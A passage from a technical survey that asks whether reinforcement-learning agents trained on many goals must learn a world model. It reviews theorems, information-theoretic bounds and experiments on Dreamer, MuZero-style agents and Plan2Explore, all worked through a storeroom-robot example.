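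Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 451 gives the same guarantee as the agent above. But failure rates tend to rise with depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed level at every depth.

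This argument requires much less precision than value matching. The robot can be badly wrong about its chances of success and still make the right first move. Giving each task its own model doesn't avoid the conclusion, because the bets have to be right whichever model produced them.

However, the theorem is about information in the policy, and Richens and colleagues say that it doesn't show how the agent uses that information. The theorem would hold even for a huge table listing the right first move for every goal. In a MuZero-style agent, the network that suggests actions could hold much of the information, and the latent dynamics function could stay as narrow as before. The theorem is therefore strong evidence about what a competent agent knows, but weaker evidence about what its world model contains.

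### Why immediate goals are different

The argument fails for agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues consider goals of the form "be in one of these states after your next action". A perfect agent for such goals has to know which action is most likely to reach the target, but not the probability that it will. Their proof uses environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

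This counts against the idea that the number of tasks is what matters. The storeroom has 800 states, so the robot could aim for any of $2^{800}$ sets of states on its next step. A robot could be perfect at all of those goals without its choices constraining any transition probability. Goals with several steps are informative because they make the agent weigh one chance against another, such as six successes in ten against seven.

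### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of experience, with ten agents for each amount. They extracted the transition probabilities with a simpler procedure that compares runs of successes with runs of failures.

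The agents broke the theorem's main assumption. At every amount of experience and every goal depth, they failed some goals completely, so the proven bound guaranteed nothing. The extraction still worked. Average error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. Some of the average errors were:

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
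|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

For a given amount of experience, the error barely falls after depth 50. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited knowledge of the environment. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 pairs of state and action, an agent sees each pair about 100 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 is typically off by about 0.03. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent's choices fit its own mistaken model of the world, their method recovers that model.

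According to the appendix, each agent learned a model from experience of moving at random, then planned with that model whenever it received a goal. The experiment shows that an observer can extract a model from an agent's behaviour, even when the agent is much less reliable than the theorem assumes. It gives no evidence that training on many goals creates a model, because these agents learned theirs before they received any goals. Testing that would require agents that learn directly from goals, without a separate loss for predicting the next state.

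### Random choices and simpler goals

Many reinforcement-learning agents choose their actions partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to these agents, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move always gets at least half the best possible success rate, but its choices give no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 attempts and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound rises from 0.105 to about 0.19 for a probability of 0.5, and from 0.021 to about 0.087 for a probability of 0.01.

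Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original ones, a condition such as "at most 6 successes in 10" covers hundreds of different sequences. The new ones offer just two sequences, a run of successes or a run of failures. If a push works with probability 0.2, a perfect robot would rather bet on seven failures in a row (a 21% chance) than on one success, but would rather bet on one success than on eight failures in a row (17%). Those two choices place the probability between about 0.19 and 0.20. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than the original bound, and the number of goals per transition grows only in proportion to $n$.

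### Hidden states

The extension to environments that the agent can't fully see is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, if the storeroom robot moves at random with its camera switched off, it will eventually make its 25 pushes. The first move is therefore still its only real decision, and to make that move well it has to know how often pushes work.

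The result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the goals refer to the true state, so the robot can achieve one without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent might not need to know the dynamics. For example, if every state produced the same observation, no policy would do better than any other. Second, there is no penalty for taking a long time, and Cifuentes notes that adding one might make the result false.

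In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies goals that refer to observations. The agent bets on whether some event will occur after a fixed series of actions. A yes-or-no bet reveals only whether the event is more likely than not. Nayebi describes pairs of environments in which a perfect agent makes the same bet on every possible event, although the probabilities differ. Asking the agent to choose between the event and lotteries with known odds makes it possible to estimate these probabilities. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. This method recovers the agent's predictions about future observations, but Nayebi says that recovering the hidden dynamics takes further assumptions.

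### Average performance

Requiring a low failure rate on every goal is demanding, since a single goal that the agent always fails makes the guarantee worthless. For environments that the agent sees in full, Nayebi assumes only that the average failure rate $\bar\delta$ over the either-or goals is low. With $N$ attempts per goal, the average error in the transition probabilities is then at most

$$\frac{t_\gamma}{\sqrt N} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c(\gamma)} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right), \qquad t_\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \quad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

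The number $\gamma$, between 0 and ½, separates close bets from clear ones. When the two branches are almost equally likely, a wrong choice barely hurts the agent's performance and so reveals little. With $\gamma = ¼$ and an average failure rate of 5%, the middle term is 0.075. This term doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows, so deeper goals can't make up for mistakes here as they can in the original theorem.

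In a large environment, an agent can also have a low average failure rate while knowing almost nothing about the dynamics. The storeroom's transition probabilities sum to one over 800 possible next states, so their average is 0.00125. Suppose a robot always bets on "at most $k$" and then wanders at random until it has made its attempts. It knows nothing about the storeroom, but it is nearly always right because most of the transitions it bets on are impossible. Averaged over all states, actions, next states and thresholds, its failure rate is at most about 0.12%, so even a 1% failure rate would not show that an agent knows the storeroom's dynamics. The average failure rate is informative only if the goals concentrate on transitions that can really happen, or if the rate is extremely low. Nayebi's main results for hidden states rule out this kind of agent by assuming that each side of the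 bet is clearly right in a fair share of cases.

### What new environments add

An agent can know every transition probability without knowing which variables control which. Suppose the storeroom's lamp turns green and its door unlocks in the same time step. The lamp might control the lock, or the lock might control the lamp, and the transition probabilities could be the same either way. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in this room without knowing which is true. However, an agent does need to know this if it has to keep working after someone disconnects the lamp.

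In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved an earlier theorem about agents of that second kind, showing that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. On this view, an agent that performs well throughout must learn more about its surroundings when its environment varies than when its rewards vary.

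### How the required goals compare with real tasks

By Nayebi's count, the original proof uses on the order of $n|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^2$ goals, one for each threshold, state, action and next state. If the storeroom robot has seven actions (four moves, opening the door, shutting it and pushing the box) and 25 attempts per goal, this comes to about 112 million goals. If we already knew that each action had at most four outcomes, and which ones, the number would fall to about 560,000. Meta-World's 45 training tasks fall far short of either figure, but XLand's second version has more than enough tasks if only the number matters.

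The content of the goals is a bigger obstacle than their number. A typical robot-arm task rewards the agent for achieving a result, such as moving an object to a target, and usually for doing it quickly. The theorem's goals require the agent to predict how often something will happen and then make the attempts, with no time limit. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, say that this class of goals "feels unnatural". That seems right, since few designers would reward a robot for failing at a specific number of pushes.

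Some ordinary tasks involve similar bets. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine or find an engineer. Its choice shows which option it expects to be more likely to succeed. But one choice gives only one comparison, and an observer would need a series of alternatives with different odds to estimate a probability closely. Richens and colleagues think that many other sets of simple tasks would also require an agent to have a world model, which is plausible, but they leave finding them to future work.

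Harwood and colleagues measure how much an observer can learn about the dynamics from behaviour on a more ordinary task. The observer starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns the best policy for one reward function. In an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, this gives the observer exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information for any reward that isn't the same in every state. For the storeroom, that is about 2,246 bits, while the dynamics have almost 4.5 million free probabilities. Since no policy of this kind can carry more than 2,246 bits, it would take about 2,000 different rewards to supply even one bit for each probability. Exact values are far more informative, so 799 rewards could be enough when a model has to match them.

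A real storeroom would need fewer rewards than this because its dynamics are far from arbitrary. But extra rewards would still help only if they made new parts of the environment matter to the agent's choices. Nayebi makes the same point, that no theorem can guarantee an agent will draw distinctions its goals never require.

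## The argument that the model stays limited to what the tasks test

An agent does not need to learn about parts of its environment that none of its goals depend on. Adding tasks should therefore broaden its world model but not necessarily make it complete. The four arguments for this view concern how the environment's parts influence one another, how a network can keep its tasks separate, how much a network can store, and how much information each task supplies.

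### Adding tasks to the storeroom

The task "reach the charger" requires the storeroom model to include the robot's position and the door. Adding "push the box to the end of the track" requires it to include the box too. A third task, "shut the door and return to cell 1", requires nothing new, because the model already includes the robot and the door. The hundredth task also requires nothing new if it rewards only some arrangement of the robot, the door and the box.

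| Tasks so far | Parts the model needs | States | Free probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | Robot, door | 40 | 10,920 |
| Also push the box to the end of the track | Robot, door, box | 200 | 278,600 |
| Also any number of goals for the robot, door and box | Robot, door, box | 200 | 278,600 |
| Also be at the door when the lamp is green | Robot, door, box, lamp | 400 | 1,117,200 |
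| Also be next to the box when the supervisor is absent | All five | 800 | 4,474,400 |

The last column counts the free transition probabilities for the robot's seven actions. A thousand tasks that involve only the robot, the door and the box require about 6% of the free probabilities in the full model.

The lamp stays out of the model until a reward depends on it, because values that ignore the lamp still ignore it after another Bellman update. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that if Bellman updates keep functions within a restricted set, a model that gives the correct updates for that set produces the same plans as the true model. A set of tasks therefore requires the model to include only the task closure, which consists of the rewarded features and whatever influences them.

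However, one new task can bring in many causes at once. Suppose the supervisor leaves when the lamp turns green and shuts the door on the way out. "Reach the charger" now involves the robot, the door, the supervisor and the lamp. The box task adds what remains, so two tasks make every part of the room relevant. Real environments are probably more like this than like the original storeroom, since most physical things affect one another at least slightly.

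The model may still omit weak influences, because training tolerates small errors. If the supervisor shuts the door about once in a thousand steps, the door will be shut on about 1% of ten-step trips to the charger. Opening it again takes one step, which lowers the value of the trip by 10%. A model that ignores the supervisor therefore gets the value wrong by about 0.1%, and training could easily leave an error that small uncorrected.

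### One network can hold many models

When a model is conditioned on the task, the constraints from different tasks no longer have to apply to the same model. In the environment with 10 states and 4 actions, nine independent rewards could leave nine models with 320 free dimensions each, instead of one model with none. A thousand tasks could leave a thousand models, each still with 320 free dimensions.

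A network can also keep tasks apart without a task label. If the tasks are video games that look different, the network can identify the game from the screen. Some designs make separation easier. For example, ScaleZero, the agent in *One Model for All Tasks*, has separate expert sub-networks.

What the model learns also depends on which parts of the network receive the goal. If only the reward and value predictors receive it, all the tasks still share one latent dynamics function, and their constraints on that function combine. If the encoder receives it too, the hidden state can carry the goal into the dynamics function, so the predictions can differ from task to task.

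Complete separation would be wasteful, though. Every storeroom task involves moving the robot, so ten separate models would have to learn the same floor plan ten times, each from a tenth of the data. An agent that has to handle new goals also can't have a model ready for each one. These are good reasons to expect a lot of sharing, but only of what the tasks have in common. A shared model of the floor still doesn't need to include the lamp. Sharing therefore supports the argument for a full model only in parts of the environment that many different rewards test.

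### Limited capacity

Even a single shared model has to fit into a network of limited size. Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, treat the choice of what to leave out as a compression problem, much like shrinking a photograph's file size while keeping it recognisable. They measure the error of a simplified model by its worst squared mistake in a Bellman update:

$$d = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\; v \in \mathcal{V},\; s} \left( \mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) - \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v(s) \right)^2$$

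A model must contain some minimum number of bits about the environment to keep its average error within an allowed level $D$. An agent with room for only $R$ bits has the reverse problem of finding the model with the lowest error that fits.

Their example is an environment made of many smaller ones that run at the same time. Each action affects all of them, and the $n$th can give a reward of at most $1/n$ per step. If there are 1,000 smaller environments, the first 100 account for about 69% of the maximum total reward. An agent that can't model all 1,000 does best to model the first ones and ignore the rest.

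The loss from such a simplification can be small. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that, for episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the simplification adds at most $2H\sqrt{D}$ per episode to the ordinary loss from learning. With ten steps and a squared error of $D = 0.0001$, the added loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible reward of 10. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) restates the analysis and stresses that the agent uses its capacity for the parts of the model it needs for planning.

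Adding tasks can worsen the shortage of capacity. Arumugam and Van Roy prove that enlarging the set of policies or functions never reduces the number of bits needed to achieve a given error. In a network that is already full, each new task may therefore displace some less important detail. But when the network has spare capacity, the same theorem supports the opposing view, because an agent with more tasks may have to store more about its environment.

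The way an agent represents values can also limit what its model learns. Grimm and colleagues consider an agent whose value functions are all weighted sums of $d$ fixed features. For this agent, a model that gives the right updates for those $d$ features is as good as the true model, however many tasks there are. If the storeroom robot's features distinguish only its position and the state of the door, adding box tasks won't give it a reason to model the box, and it will do badly at those tasks.

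In a deep network, however, the features aren't fixed, and training on box tasks can create features for the box. Developers can also enlarge the network, though even a small one can handle 800 states. Compression can even favour general knowledge, because the rule "objects stay where they are until something moves them" takes less room than a list of particular cases and also covers objects that no task has involved.

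The capacity argument is therefore strongest for environments like the physical world, which no network could store in full. Even there, the theory describes only the best possible compression, and Arumugam and Van Roy leave open how to find it in large environments. An ordinary trained network may keep useless details and lose useful ones.

### How much information a task supplies

Harwood and colleagues derive their figure of $n \log_2 m$ bits per best policy, for $n$ states and $m$ actions, from a symmetry. The policies they consider choose one fixed action in each state, so there are $m^n$ of them. If policy A is best in one environment, swapping the effects of A's and B's actions in every state where they differ gives an environment where policy B is best.

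Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of all possible environments, ignoring ties, which are negligibly rare. Learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to a fraction $1/m^n$, which provides $n \log_2 m$ bits of information.

With 20 states and 5 actions, one policy gives about 46 bits of information. The dynamics have 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 free probabilities. Specifying each one to 8 bits would take 15,200 bits, and so at least 328 tasks.

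The figure is lower if the observer only wants to place each probability within an interval of width 1/256. The observer already knows that the 20 probabilities for each state and action sum to one, so most of them must be small, and about 9,500 bits are enough. That requires at least 206 tasks. Under either standard, the number of tasks needed is probably higher, because tasks with similar rewards tend to have similar best policies and so provide much of the same information.

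These figures assume an observer who initially treats all transition probabilities as equally likely. If the observer instead knows that each action is deterministic and leads to one of five known cells, the entire dynamics contain at most 232 bits, an amount five policies could supply.

A more serious limitation of the count is that it considers only which action is best, while MuZero also trains on rewards and values. In the same environment, exact action values for 19 independent rewards would determine all 1,900 probabilities. The count therefore shows that the best policies for 50 or 100 tasks can't by themselves reveal arbitrary dynamics in detail, but it doesn't limit what a model can learn while the agent practises those tasks.

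### How much data many tasks need

Learning theorists have studied how much experience an agent needs before it can plan for a given set of rewards. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore without any reward, then give it reward functions. The agent has to use its recorded experience to find a good policy for each one.

Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps per episode and $\epsilon$ the allowed loss of total reward. For a single reward known in advance, the number of episodes needed grows as $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$. Jin and colleagues proved that covering every possible reward takes at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes, which is $S$ times as many. Their algorithm comes close to this minimum, apart from extra factors of $H$.

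*Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) studies cases between these extremes. In one, every reward is a weighted mix of $d$ known objectives, as when passengers in a self-driving car want different balances of speed and comfort. In another, the agent must plan for $N$ rewards that don't depend on the data it collects.

| Rewards the agent must be able to plan for | Data needed, relative to one reward | Storeroom example |
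|---|---|---|
| One reward | 1 | 1 |
| $N$ fixed rewards | $\log N$ | About 7 for 1,000 rewards |
| Any mix of $d$ objectives | The smaller of $d$ and $S$ | 5 for five objectives |
| Any reward at all | $S$ | 800 |

The table leaves out constants, factors of $H$ and smaller logarithmic terms, so the numbers show only how the requirements grow. By this measure, a list of fixed rewards would need about $e^{800}$ entries to be as demanding as covering every reward.

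*Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gave an earlier rate for $N$ rewards that also grew with $\log N$. Wu and colleagues found an error in its proof, and their correction adds a factor of $S$ to the rate. The error doesn't affect the logarithmic entry in the table, which comes from Wu and colleagues' own algorithm.

Extra fixed rewards need so little data because planning uses averages. Suppose the robot has tried one action 100 times from the same state, and a value function ranges from 0 to 1. Its estimate of the average next value is typically off by at most 0.05, whether there are 8 possible next states or 800. With 1,000 value functions, the chance that at least one estimate is badly wrong is greater, but a moderate amount of extra data offsets this.

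The same 100 trials can't accurately estimate 799 free probabilities. An estimate that has to work for every reward at once therefore needs much more data. In *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the main term of the error bound for this case grows with $\sqrt{S}$.

An agent can therefore plan well for 1,000 tasks while many of its transition probabilities are still inaccurate. This supports the argument that models stay limited, but the amount of data needed for a set of tasks doesn't reliably show what a model contains. The agent in Jin and colleagues' study builds a complete table of estimated transition probabilities and plans with it. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* also reports that its agent visits every state and action often enough to estimate the dynamics accurately from its data. An agent may collect more data than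 its tasks need, and a network trained only on values may learn less than its data would allow.

Even planning for every possible reward doesn't require accuracy everywhere. Jin and colleagues let their agent ignore any state that no policy can reach with probability at least $\epsilon/(2SH^2)$. In the storeroom, with 50-step episodes and an allowed loss of 0.1, this threshold is about 1 in 40 million. Such a state has almost no effect on the reward an agent can expect from the start of an episode.

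### Models of the actions that work

Richens and colleagues' theorem recovers the whole transition function because it assumes the agent is competent at goals involving every state and action. Two papers from 2026 assume competence at fewer goals and recover only part of the function.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) limits the goals to actions that work. An *affordance* is a combination of state and action in which the action achieves its intended result. For the storeroom robot, pushing the box is an affordance when the robot is next to the box, but not when it is across the room.

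Suppose an agent handles sequences of up to $n$ steps involving these actions. On a random task, its chance of success is within $\zeta$ of the best possible, except with probability $\delta$. An observer can then recover the transition probabilities of the afforded actions, with a typical error of about

$$\phi = \frac12\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{n(1-\zeta)}}.$$

With $n = 100$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, this is about 0.055. If $\delta$ is 0.05, the chance that an estimate is off by another 0.05 or more is at most 2.8%. The proof assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent. This may not be true of a real agent, since one gap in its knowledge could cause many failures.

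The recovered model is partial because it leaves out actions, not features of the environment. For an action that works, the theorem covers the probability of every next state, and a state of the storeroom includes the colour of the lamp. An agent competent at all its goals would therefore have to know how the lamp behaves, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that the agent can remain ignorant of it.

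Khetarpal and colleagues also show why designers might prefer a model restricted in this way. If a task requires one particular sequence of four actions from a choice of 50, random search takes about 6.25 million attempts on average. If only five actions are worth considering, it takes 625. But if the restricted model leaves out an action the task requires, the search never succeeds. A safer method occasionally tries actions outside the restricted set. For sequences of four actions, it takes at most about 30 times as many attempts as the best fixed mixture of restricted and unrestricted search. This gives designers a reason to keep a broader model available.

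The experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. In both versions of the system, a pretrained large language model predicted the result of each action. One version searched through all the actions, while the other searched only those that the language model had first listed as possible. Each search ran at most four simulations, and the results are averages over four runs.

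| Task | Search over all actions | Search over listed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks: steps to finish | Not finished in 10 | 5 |
| 5 blocks: reward in the test environment | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 blocks: reward in the test environment | −0.84 | 0.21 |

With three blocks, the restricted search still made slightly more calls to the language model, about 43 compared with 40. When a hand-written program listed the possible actions instead, the number of calls fell to about 16 and the robot finished in two steps. The results suggest that a restricted model can be better for planning when there is little time to search. They don't show that training on a few tasks produces a restricted model, because the language model had learned from a huge range of text and the researchers restricted it only when they used it.

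### Testing a model piece by piece

Lu and colleagues go further and test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. The storeroom robot again uses its first move to bet on ten pushes, each of which succeeds with probability $p$, but it now chooses between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$. The lower number is more likely whenever $p$ is below $(r+1)/11$. If $p$ is 0.7, a perfect robot prefers seven successes to six, which puts $p$ above 0.636, and seven to eight, which puts $p$ below 0.727. The method's estimate is 0.682.

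For $n$ attempts and a failure rate of at most $\delta$ on these goals, with $\delta$ below one half, the error for a transition with probability $P$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

With 100 attempts, $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, that is about 0.037. Richens and colleagues' bound gives 0.053 for the same number of attempts. The agent also only needs to be competent at goals about this one transition, so its failures at other goals don't weaken the result.

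The method certifies a transition only if its true probability falls within the range implied by the agent's choices, so an auditor must already know that probability, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. The check also guarantees much of the certified accuracy, because it rejects transitions where the agent's choices imply a range that excludes the true probability.

Lu and colleagues tested this on ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent built a model from 4,000 random steps and planned with it. As the number of attempts increased, the average error fell for certified transitions and stayed high for the others. The certificate selects accurate transitions, which partly explains this contrast.

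A more informative test, in a maze with 625 states, showed that an agent can be competent in one part of an environment and not in another. The researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but when it had to find the pen and write on the paper, it wandered and often got stuck in loops.

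However, the agent's knowledge was patchy because its random exploration had covered some places better than others. Its tasks had no influence on what it learned, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model trained on many tasks stays limited to them. Lu and colleagues suggest a training approach that would come closer to such a test. Developers would train an agent on goals that isolate important transitions, starting with bottlenecks such as the key and the door, and gradually extend the set of transitions it handles reliably.

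Failure on a goal doesn't show that the agent lacks the relevant knowledge. A robot that fails every box task might still have a model that predicts the box perfectly. Lu and colleagues make no claim about how accurate the model is where certification fails, because the agent may have planned badly with a correct model. They also prove that if an agent does badly on every goal in some set, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. An observer who assumes that the agent is competent could therefore recover the wrong dynamics. Khetarpal and colleagues' theorem is similarly limited, since it guarantees that the agent knows about the actions that work but doesn't rule out that it knows about the rest.

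## The argument that the training loss matters more than the number of tasks

Many agents train on self-supervised losses, which don't use reward but can also make an agent learn about its environment. If an agent trained on 80 tasks knows a lot about the dynamics, the main reason may be that its designers added a loss for predicting what happens next. The same loss might have produced much the same knowledge with a single task. This argument applies to Dreamer agents, to versions of MuZero with added self-supervised losses, and to ScaleZero, whose loss includes a term for predicting its own next hidden state.

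How much a model learns from a self-supervised loss depends on the loss's form. Designers commonly use observation reconstruction, latent prediction or contrastive prediction, and each lets the model omit different information.

### Reconstructing observations

At each step, DreamerV3 updates a running memory $h_t$ from the previous memory, hidden state and action. A dynamics predictor estimates the new hidden state from this memory alone. The encoder then computes the actual hidden state $z_t$ from the memory and the new image $x_t$, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

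The decoder keeps the storeroom's lamp in the hidden state, but it works from a hidden state that already reflects the current image, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that the model can predict the lamp's next colour. DreamerV3 learns to predict it through a separate dynamics loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} = \max\Big(1,\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\big\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]\Big)$$

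The KL term measures how far the predictor's probabilities $p$ are from the encoder's probabilities $q$. The symbol sg ("stop-gradient") means that this loss adjusts the predictor to match the encoder without changing the encoder.

The "max" in the formula switches the loss off whenever the mismatch is below 1 nat, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. Hafner and colleagues included it so that training concentrates on reconstruction once predictions are good. As a result, the model may never learn how a minor feature behaves. Suppose the lamp changes colour once in ten steps on average and everything else in the room is predictable. A model that gives red and green equal chances at every step has a mismatch of about 0.69 nats, which is below the threshold. The dynamics loss would never correct this model, even though the hidden state records the lamp's colour perfectly.

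Reconstruction error also depends on how much of the image a feature covers. A lamp that covers four pixels of a 64 × 64 image accounts for about 0.1% of it, so leaving it out adds little to the error. Leaving out a large moving background adds much more, whether or not the background affects any task. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), when researchers replaced the background with real-world scenes, DreamerPro, a variant that doesn't reconstruct pixels, outperformed Dreamer more than fivefold. Reconstruction therefore broadens what a model learns, but what it learns depends on what the camera shows. Learning about something the camera doesn't show reduces this loss only if it helps to predict later images.

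### Predicting the next hidden state

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, describe an agent for robot control that has no decoder. Like MuZero, it predicts rewards and values, but it also has to predict its own next hidden state. Its encoder $h$ turns the current observation into a hidden state $z$, and its latent dynamics function uses $z$ and the action to predict the next hidden state $z'$. The encoder then processes the real next observation $s'$, and training penalises the difference:

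$$\sum_{t=0}^{H} \lambda^t \Big( 20\,\lVert z'_t - \mathrm{sg}(h(s'_t)) \rVert^2 + 0.1\,\ell^r_t + 0.1\,\ell^v_t \Big)$$

Here $\ell^r$ and $\ell^v$ are the reward and value losses, $H$ is 3, and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so later steps count for less. The latent-prediction term has 200 times the weight of each other term. The terms are on different scales, so the weights alone don't show how much each contributes to learning.

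In latent prediction, if the encoder gave the same hidden state for every observation, the model could predict the next hidden state perfectly even though it contained no information about the environment. The stop-gradient makes this collapse less likely, because training can't reduce the error by moving the target towards the prediction. The reward and value losses also help, since a constant hidden state can't be used to predict rewards and values that vary.

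These safeguards don't protect a feature that no reward depends on. In the storeroom, a hidden state that contains only the robot's position and the door can predict its own successor exactly. Adding the lamp increases the loss. If the hidden state represents red as 0 and green as 1, and the lamp changes colour with probability 0.1, the best prediction is 0.1 after red and 0.9 after green. The average squared error is then 0.09, compared with zero for a model that ignores the lamp. Hafner and colleagues warn of a similar problem in DreamerV3, where the dynamics could become trivial to predict because the hidden state contains too little information about the inputs.

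Latent prediction makes a model more accurate about whatever its hidden state contains. A model trained only on values can confuse two cells equally far from the charger. If the encoder gives those cells different hidden states, latent prediction penalises the confusion at every step. Latent prediction also adds features to the hidden state that help predict the ones already there, so it follows chains of influence much as the task closure does.

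Even perfect latent prediction may not give the full dynamics of a random environment, because a model trained with squared error learns only the average next state. If the hidden state has one number for the lamp and one for the supervisor, the averages give the chance that the lamp will be green and the chance that the supervisor will be present, but not whether the two tend to change together.

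### Picking the true next state from a set

Contrastive prediction closes the loophole in another way. The model predicts the next hidden state, $\hat z$, and then has to pick the real one, $z^+$, from a set that also contains $N$ hidden states from other moments. A typical loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\hat z \cdot z^+}}{e^{\hat z \cdot z^+} + \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\hat z \cdot z_j^-}},$$

where the dot product measures how similar two hidden states are. If every observation had the same hidden state, the model could only guess, so a complete collapse would give a high loss.

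The alternatives determine what the hidden state has to include. If they come from random moments, the robot's position, the box and the door usually identify the right answer. The lamp matters only when an alternative matches the true state in everything else. This happens about 2% of the time with 15 alternatives drawn evenly from the storeroom's 800 states, and about 27% of the time with 255. Even then, the lamp helps only if the model can predict its colour better than chance.

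DreamerPro uses a related objective based on clustering. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* also describes DreamingV2, another variant without reconstruction, which outperformed DreamerV2 by over 30% on simulated robot-arm tasks. An agent can therefore do well without reconstructing its observations, but these results don't identify which features its model has dropped.

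| Loss | What it encourages the hidden state to include | Does it favour including the lamp? |
|---|---|---|
| Observation reconstruction | Anything that noticeably changes the image | Yes, if the lamp is in view and large enough |
| Latent prediction | Anything that helps predict features already in the hidden state | No, unless a reward or another feature depends on it |
| Contrastive prediction | Predictable features that distinguish the true next state from the alternatives | Sometimes, if the alternatives are similar enough |

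### What Dreamer agents learn from one task or none

Hafner and colleagues tested how much DreamerV3 relies on each learning signal by stopping either the reward and value losses or the reconstruction loss from shaping its hidden states. Across 14 varied tasks, performance depended mostly on reconstruction, though the reward and value signals improved it further on some tasks.

Each agent in this test had only one task, so the number of tasks can't explain the result. The result shows that hidden states learned without reward can contain most of what an agent needs to act well. However, the researchers measured scores, and a high score doesn't show that the model also contains information about things its task never involves.

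The same model can generate video, which shows more directly what it has learned. After five frames from a maze, a four-legged robot or Minecraft, DreamerV3 predicted the next 45 frames from the agent's actions alone. Hafner and colleagues present these as examples and don't measure their accuracy. Still, training only on rewards and values would not require a model to learn what a maze wall looks like.

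Minecraft is a good test of what an agent can learn from one task in a varied environment. Every episode uses a new, randomly generated world. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, plus tiny rewards and penalties for gaining and losing health. DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a designed sequence of easier tasks. Every trained agent found at least one within 100 million steps, although by the end of training only 0.4% of episodes produced a diamond. The reward function never changed, so the variety came from the worlds. The result is therefore evidence about the combination of environment variety and a reconstruction loss, and it can't show how much each contributed.

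*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) went further and removed task rewards from the training of the model. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has a Dreamer-style world model and five small networks that each predict features of the next image. The agent plans routes to places where these predictions differ, because it probably lacks experience there. It doesn't keep seeking out a lamp that changes at random, because with enough data all five networks make the same average prediction.

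After exploration, the researchers gave the agent a reward function. The agent used it to label its recorded experience, learned to predict the reward, and trained a policy entirely inside its world model. On 20 simulated control tasks with camera input, it nearly matched a Dreamer agent that had received the task's reward throughout, and it did better on one task, making a one-legged robot hop. In a second test, Plan2Explore explored for only 1,000 episodes, then collected 100 to 150 more with the reward available, and was competitive with Dreamer on all the tasks tested.

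This is the strongest evidence that an agent doesn't need many task rewards to learn widely useful dynamics. But another experiment shows that the loss isn't enough by itself. Sekar and colleagues trained a Dreamer agent to make a simulated cheetah run forward, then tested its model on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. It failed at all three, doing about as well as an agent that had explored at random. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. Both agents had a reconstruction loss and the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from their data. A cheetah that always runs forward produces few examples of the movements involved in a flip.

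Neither experiment shows that the model encodes information that is irrelevant to every task. In these simulations, nearly everything that changes is part of the robot's body, and most tasks depend on how the body moves, so there is little irrelevant information to leave out, as in Go.

### Training on 80 tasks

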